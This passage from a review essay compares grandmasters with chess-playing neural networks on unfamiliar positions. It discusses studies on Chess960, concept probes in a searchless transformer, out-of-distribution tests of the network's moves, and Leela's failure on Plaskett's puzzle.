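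In *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk (2013) tested a stronger group of three grandmasters and eight international masters, along with 11 weaker players and novices. The participants lay in a brain scanner, viewed a series of boards for two seconds each, and had to notice when a board repeated. With normal positions, the masters were right 98 per cent of the time and the weaker group 84 per cent. With scrambled boards, the figures were 89 and 86 per cent, a difference too small to separate the groups. The masters also reported keeping track of about 21 pieces on normal boards and 10 on scrambled ones.

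A parietal region associated with attention and working memory was more active for scrambled boards than for normal ones, and the increase was larger in the masters. Bartlett and colleagues infer that masters actively search for chunks when none come to them automatically. This is plausible, but any extra effort might produce the same activity. The increase also correlated (at about 0.5) with the number of pieces participants reported tracking on scrambled boards, but this calculation combined both groups, so the correlation may only reflect the masters' higher figures on both measures.

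### Grandmasters at Chess960

A fall in strength at Chess960 would be hard to interpret if the shuffled starting positions were simply more difficult. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, estimated the difficulty of each one from Stockfish's evaluations. The cost of finding the best move, in bits of information, is

S = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10))

where Δ is the gap in centipawns between the best move and the second best. If the two moves are equally good, S is 1 bit. If the best move is ahead by 10 centipawns, S is 0.45, and at 50 centipawns it is almost zero. Added up over the first ten moves by each side, the total ranged from 2.6 to 17.2 bits across the 960 positions. The ordinary starting position came out close to the average. By this measure, at least, Chess960 openings aren't harder in general, only less familiar.

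The best players in ordinary chess also tend to be the best at Chess960, which its promoters call Freestyle Chess. *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings* (TarjeiJS, 2025) reported the game's first rating list, which covered 578 players. Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana took the first three places, in the same order as on FIDE's classical list. Exceptions included the reigning world champion, Dommaraju Gukesh, who was 26th, 21 places below his classical ranking. Carlsen later beat Caruana 2.5–1.5 to win the 2026 Freestyle world championship (FIDE, 2026).

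The list may agree with the classical one partly because of how it was set up, since it drew on only five events and Carlsen entered it with a rating of 2830. If the organisers also based other players' starting ratings on their classical ones, the two lists would have been similar before anyone played a game.

Because ratings are relative, they also can't show how much worse grandmasters play when the pieces are shuffled. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same grandmasters' errors in standard and shuffled chess, with equal thinking time. The closest evidence is from Chassy and Gobet, who describe a drop in skill when players use unfamiliar openings, large enough to bring a grandmaster down to master level.

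### Concepts that fade in a network

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used Chess960 to test whether a network has general chess concepts or only memorised typical configurations. They studied Ruoss and colleagues' largest searchless transformer, which has 270 million parameters, and chose six concepts: open files and diagonals, knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is safe from enemy pawns), control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, and pawn advances on either side of the board.

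The ordinary positions came from a collection of 1,500 that experts had already labelled by theme. For Chess960, the researchers compiled 240 positions from high-level games, 40 per concept, and had players rated above 2200 label them. They then fitted three kinds of probe to the activations after layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The most accurate kind adapts the method that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero. It looks for a direction v that makes this quantity small:

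λ|v| + average of max(0, v · r⁻ − v · r⁺)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the activations for a position with the concept and one without it. If the position with the concept scores 3 and the other scores 5, the pair adds 2 to the average. If the position with the concept scores higher, the pair adds nothing. The first term again favours directions that use few activations. Another probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The third was a small neural network that received the activations for all 79 input tokens instead of one.

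The table gives the accuracy of the first kind of probe.

| Concept | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Advances of the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Advances of the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
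| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

Accuracy also fell with depth, from up to about 85 per cent in the early layers to typically between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do and that the later ones become "alien". They take the drop in accuracy on Chess960 as a sign that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding.

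A more ordinary explanation for the fading is that the network's only task is to estimate the chance of winning after a given move. Suppose a knight outpost raises the estimate from 55 to 65 per cent. Once an earlier layer has taken the outpost into account, the last layers need the 65 but not the reason for it. Ruoss and colleagues give the network 16 layers, not the 18 that Lomasov and colleagues mention, so layer 15 is at or next to the end. A concept that is hard to detect there may already have affected the estimate, or it may have faded without ever affecting it. Removing the information at layer 5 and checking whether the network's moves got worse would distinguish the two.

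High accuracy at layer 2 isn't strong evidence of human-like representation either. A probe may be able to detect pawns in the centre almost directly from the input, and Lomasov and colleagues don't report fitting any probes to the raw board for comparison.

The small number of positions is another weakness. Each position supplies 1,024 activations to the simpler probes, but the Chess960 set has only 40 positions per concept, and five-fold cross-validation leaves 32 of them for training. The third probe received the most information but was the least accurate for every concept, which often happens when a flexible model has too few examples. If each Chess960 test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, the standard error would be about five percentage points. Most of the individual falls are therefore uncertain. An overall decline is much more credible because accuracy fell for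 all six concepts with all three probes.

The decline is also smaller than the 10 to 20 per cent that Lomasov and colleagues give in their summary. Their detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. Some of this decline may be unrelated to Chess960, because the test positions came from a different collection and different people probably labelled them. Testing the probes on a second collection of ordinary positions would show how much accuracy they lose from the change of collection alone.

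People also do worse in unfamiliar positions, so even a drop in performance caused entirely by the shuffled pieces wouldn't distinguish the network from them. The experts who labelled the Chess960 set could recognise the concepts there, but they had no two-second limit. Asking other strong players to classify the same boards at a glance would give a human result to compare with the network's.

Lomasov and colleagues also cite a collapse in the network's play at Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues measured this fall, from a rating of 2054 to 1539 against other programs, in their smallest network, which has 9 million parameters. Lichess rates Chess960 separately, so the difference isn't an exact measure of lost strength, but it is probably too large to come only from the change of rating pool.

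### Rules that survive, strategy that partly does

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, came to a more favourable conclusion about a very similar network. They trained their own 270-million-parameter transformer on the same Lichess positions, with Stockfish's preferred move as the target. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. This let them test the network on kinds of position it had certainly never seen.

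The program didn't screen out illegal moves, so the test covered the rules of chess as well as the quality of play.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with excluded piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
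| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had never seen a third queen, but it could still move one correctly. Mészáros and colleagues call this compositional generalisation, which means applying familiar parts in new combinations. All four of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king. In one of them, the black queen could have given checkmate on g2, but leaving its square exposed Black's king to White's queen. But 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece, so the network usually handled pins correctly.

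The puzzles are also the fairest test of move quality, because each has only one good move. The network solved 58.8 per cent of the ordinary puzzles from start to finish and 54.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles of each kind, that gap is only slightly larger than chance might produce. The network agreed with Stockfish much less often in game positions with extra pieces, but that result is harder to judge. A player with a second queen can often win in many ways, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a mistake.

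Chess960 starting positions have the same problem, since several first moves may be about equally good. But the network's moves there suggest a bias carried over from ordinary chess. It advanced the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 72 per cent of the 959 positions, while Stockfish did so in 28 per cent and varied its choice much more with the arrangement of the pieces. A program that always advanced the d-pawn two squares would match Stockfish's move 15.6 per cent of the time, so the network's match rate of 22.7 per cent isn't much of an improvement.

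The drop in performance is clearer in complete games. Mészáros and colleagues had the network play 500 games of ordinary chess and 500 of Chess960 against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61 per cent in ordinary chess, just behind the second-strongest version, and 36 per cent in Chess960, just behind the second-weakest. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network didn't lose points by choosing bad opening moves. It was weaker in the positions that followed, which suggests that its knowledge of later play also depends on familiar arrangements.

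The network's Lichess rating was nearly the same in ordinary one-minute games (1550) and in Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and statistical patterns, so they too play worse in Chess960. This may be right, but the two sets of opponents differed too much for the ratings to show it. Humans were the opponents in 14 per cent of the ordinary games and 57 per cent of the Chess960 games, and the opponents' average rating was 1572 in the ordinary games and 2041 in Chess960. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1571 should score about 6 per cent against opponents rated 2041, yet the network scored 30 per cent. Either the opponents' strength varied widely or 100 games weren't enough for the rating to settle.

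The network did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. About 96 per cent of its moves were legal, but it finished last in the tournament, with a score of 15 per cent. It won 76 of its 500 games, 45 as Black and 31 as White. It may have done slightly better as Black because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, although it had never trained to win that way.

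These results are compatible with those of Lomasov and colleagues. The two networks learned from almost the same positions, and both sets of tests suggest that their strategic knowledge is partly tied to how pieces are usually arranged. Their knowledge of how pieces move carries over much better to unfamiliar positions, perhaps because every training position gives practice in it.

### Plaskett's puzzle

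Composers design some chess positions to defeat pattern recognition. In 1970, Gijs van Breukelen composed one of the best known, which became famous when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it, but Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, found the answer during a break in the park.

White begins with a knight check, 1.Nf6+, then gives up the knight and promotes a pawn to a queen. Black wins the new queen with a knight fork, and White finally gives checkmate with a bishop. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the forced checkmate takes 15 moves, and White appears to be losing for most of them.

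In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave the corrected version to Stockfish 14 and Leela. Stockfish found the checkmate in 24 minutes, after examining nearly 1.9 billion positions. Leela examined 60 million without finding it, although the researchers estimated that it had 34 times as much computing power after adjusting for the different hardware.

Leela's policy gave the winning move, 1.Nf6+, a probability of 7.4 per cent and the capture 1.Nxe3 a probability of 15.8 per cent. The search then devoted 92.5 per cent of its positions to the capture and 7.4 per cent to the winning move. The capture is missing from the published list of Leela's five highest-rated moves, which is hard to reconcile with its share of the search. When Maharaj and colleagues played 1.Nf6+ for Leela, it found the checkmate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from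 the same point.

The failure therefore lies in how the network and the search work together. The policy didn't rule out the winning move, and the same network and search could find the rest once the first move was supplied. But the lines after 1.Nf6+ are scored poorly until the search reaches the checkmate, so the search kept returning to other moves. Leela had already searched about 4.4 million positions after the right move, close to the 5.5 million it later needed. It might have succeeded with a search that divided its effort more evenly, or with the same search and a network that recognised the sacrifice.

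Stockfish also searches selectively, spending less time on moves that seem unpromising. After a shorter search of the original version, its top five moves did not include 1.Nf6+. But it gradually removes those restrictions as it searches deeper, so it eventually found the checkmate.

### Does the network fail like a person?

Plaskett's puzzle is the closest case, since Leela and several grandmasters all missed a win that begins with a seemingly hopeless sacrifice. Still, it is only one puzzle, and nobody recorded which moves the grandmasters considered or how long they tried. Maharaj and colleagues suggest that Tal may have imagined the final checkmate first and then looked for a way to reach it. If so, Leela's search can't imitate his method, because it always works forwards from the current position.

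Strong players and searchless networks both do worse on unfamiliar boards, where the usual arrangements disappear, but both keep some of their ability. Almost any learner does worse on material unlike its training, so this shared decline is weak evidence that the two have stored the same patterns. The network, however, chose illegal moves on nearly a tenth of the artificial boards, whereas a grandmaster would very rarely try one just because the board held too many knights. Unlike the network, a grandmaster can also spend longer on a strange position.

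Comparing individual mistakes would be more informative than comparing average scores. Researchers could give grandmasters and a searchless network the same Chess960 positions, with a few seconds per position, and check whether they miss the same moves more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Positions from ordinary openings would be the baseline. If the mistakes overlapped more when the pieces were shuffled, the grandmasters and the network would probably be falling back on similar habits, such as advancing the d-pawn regardless of where the pieces behind it stand.
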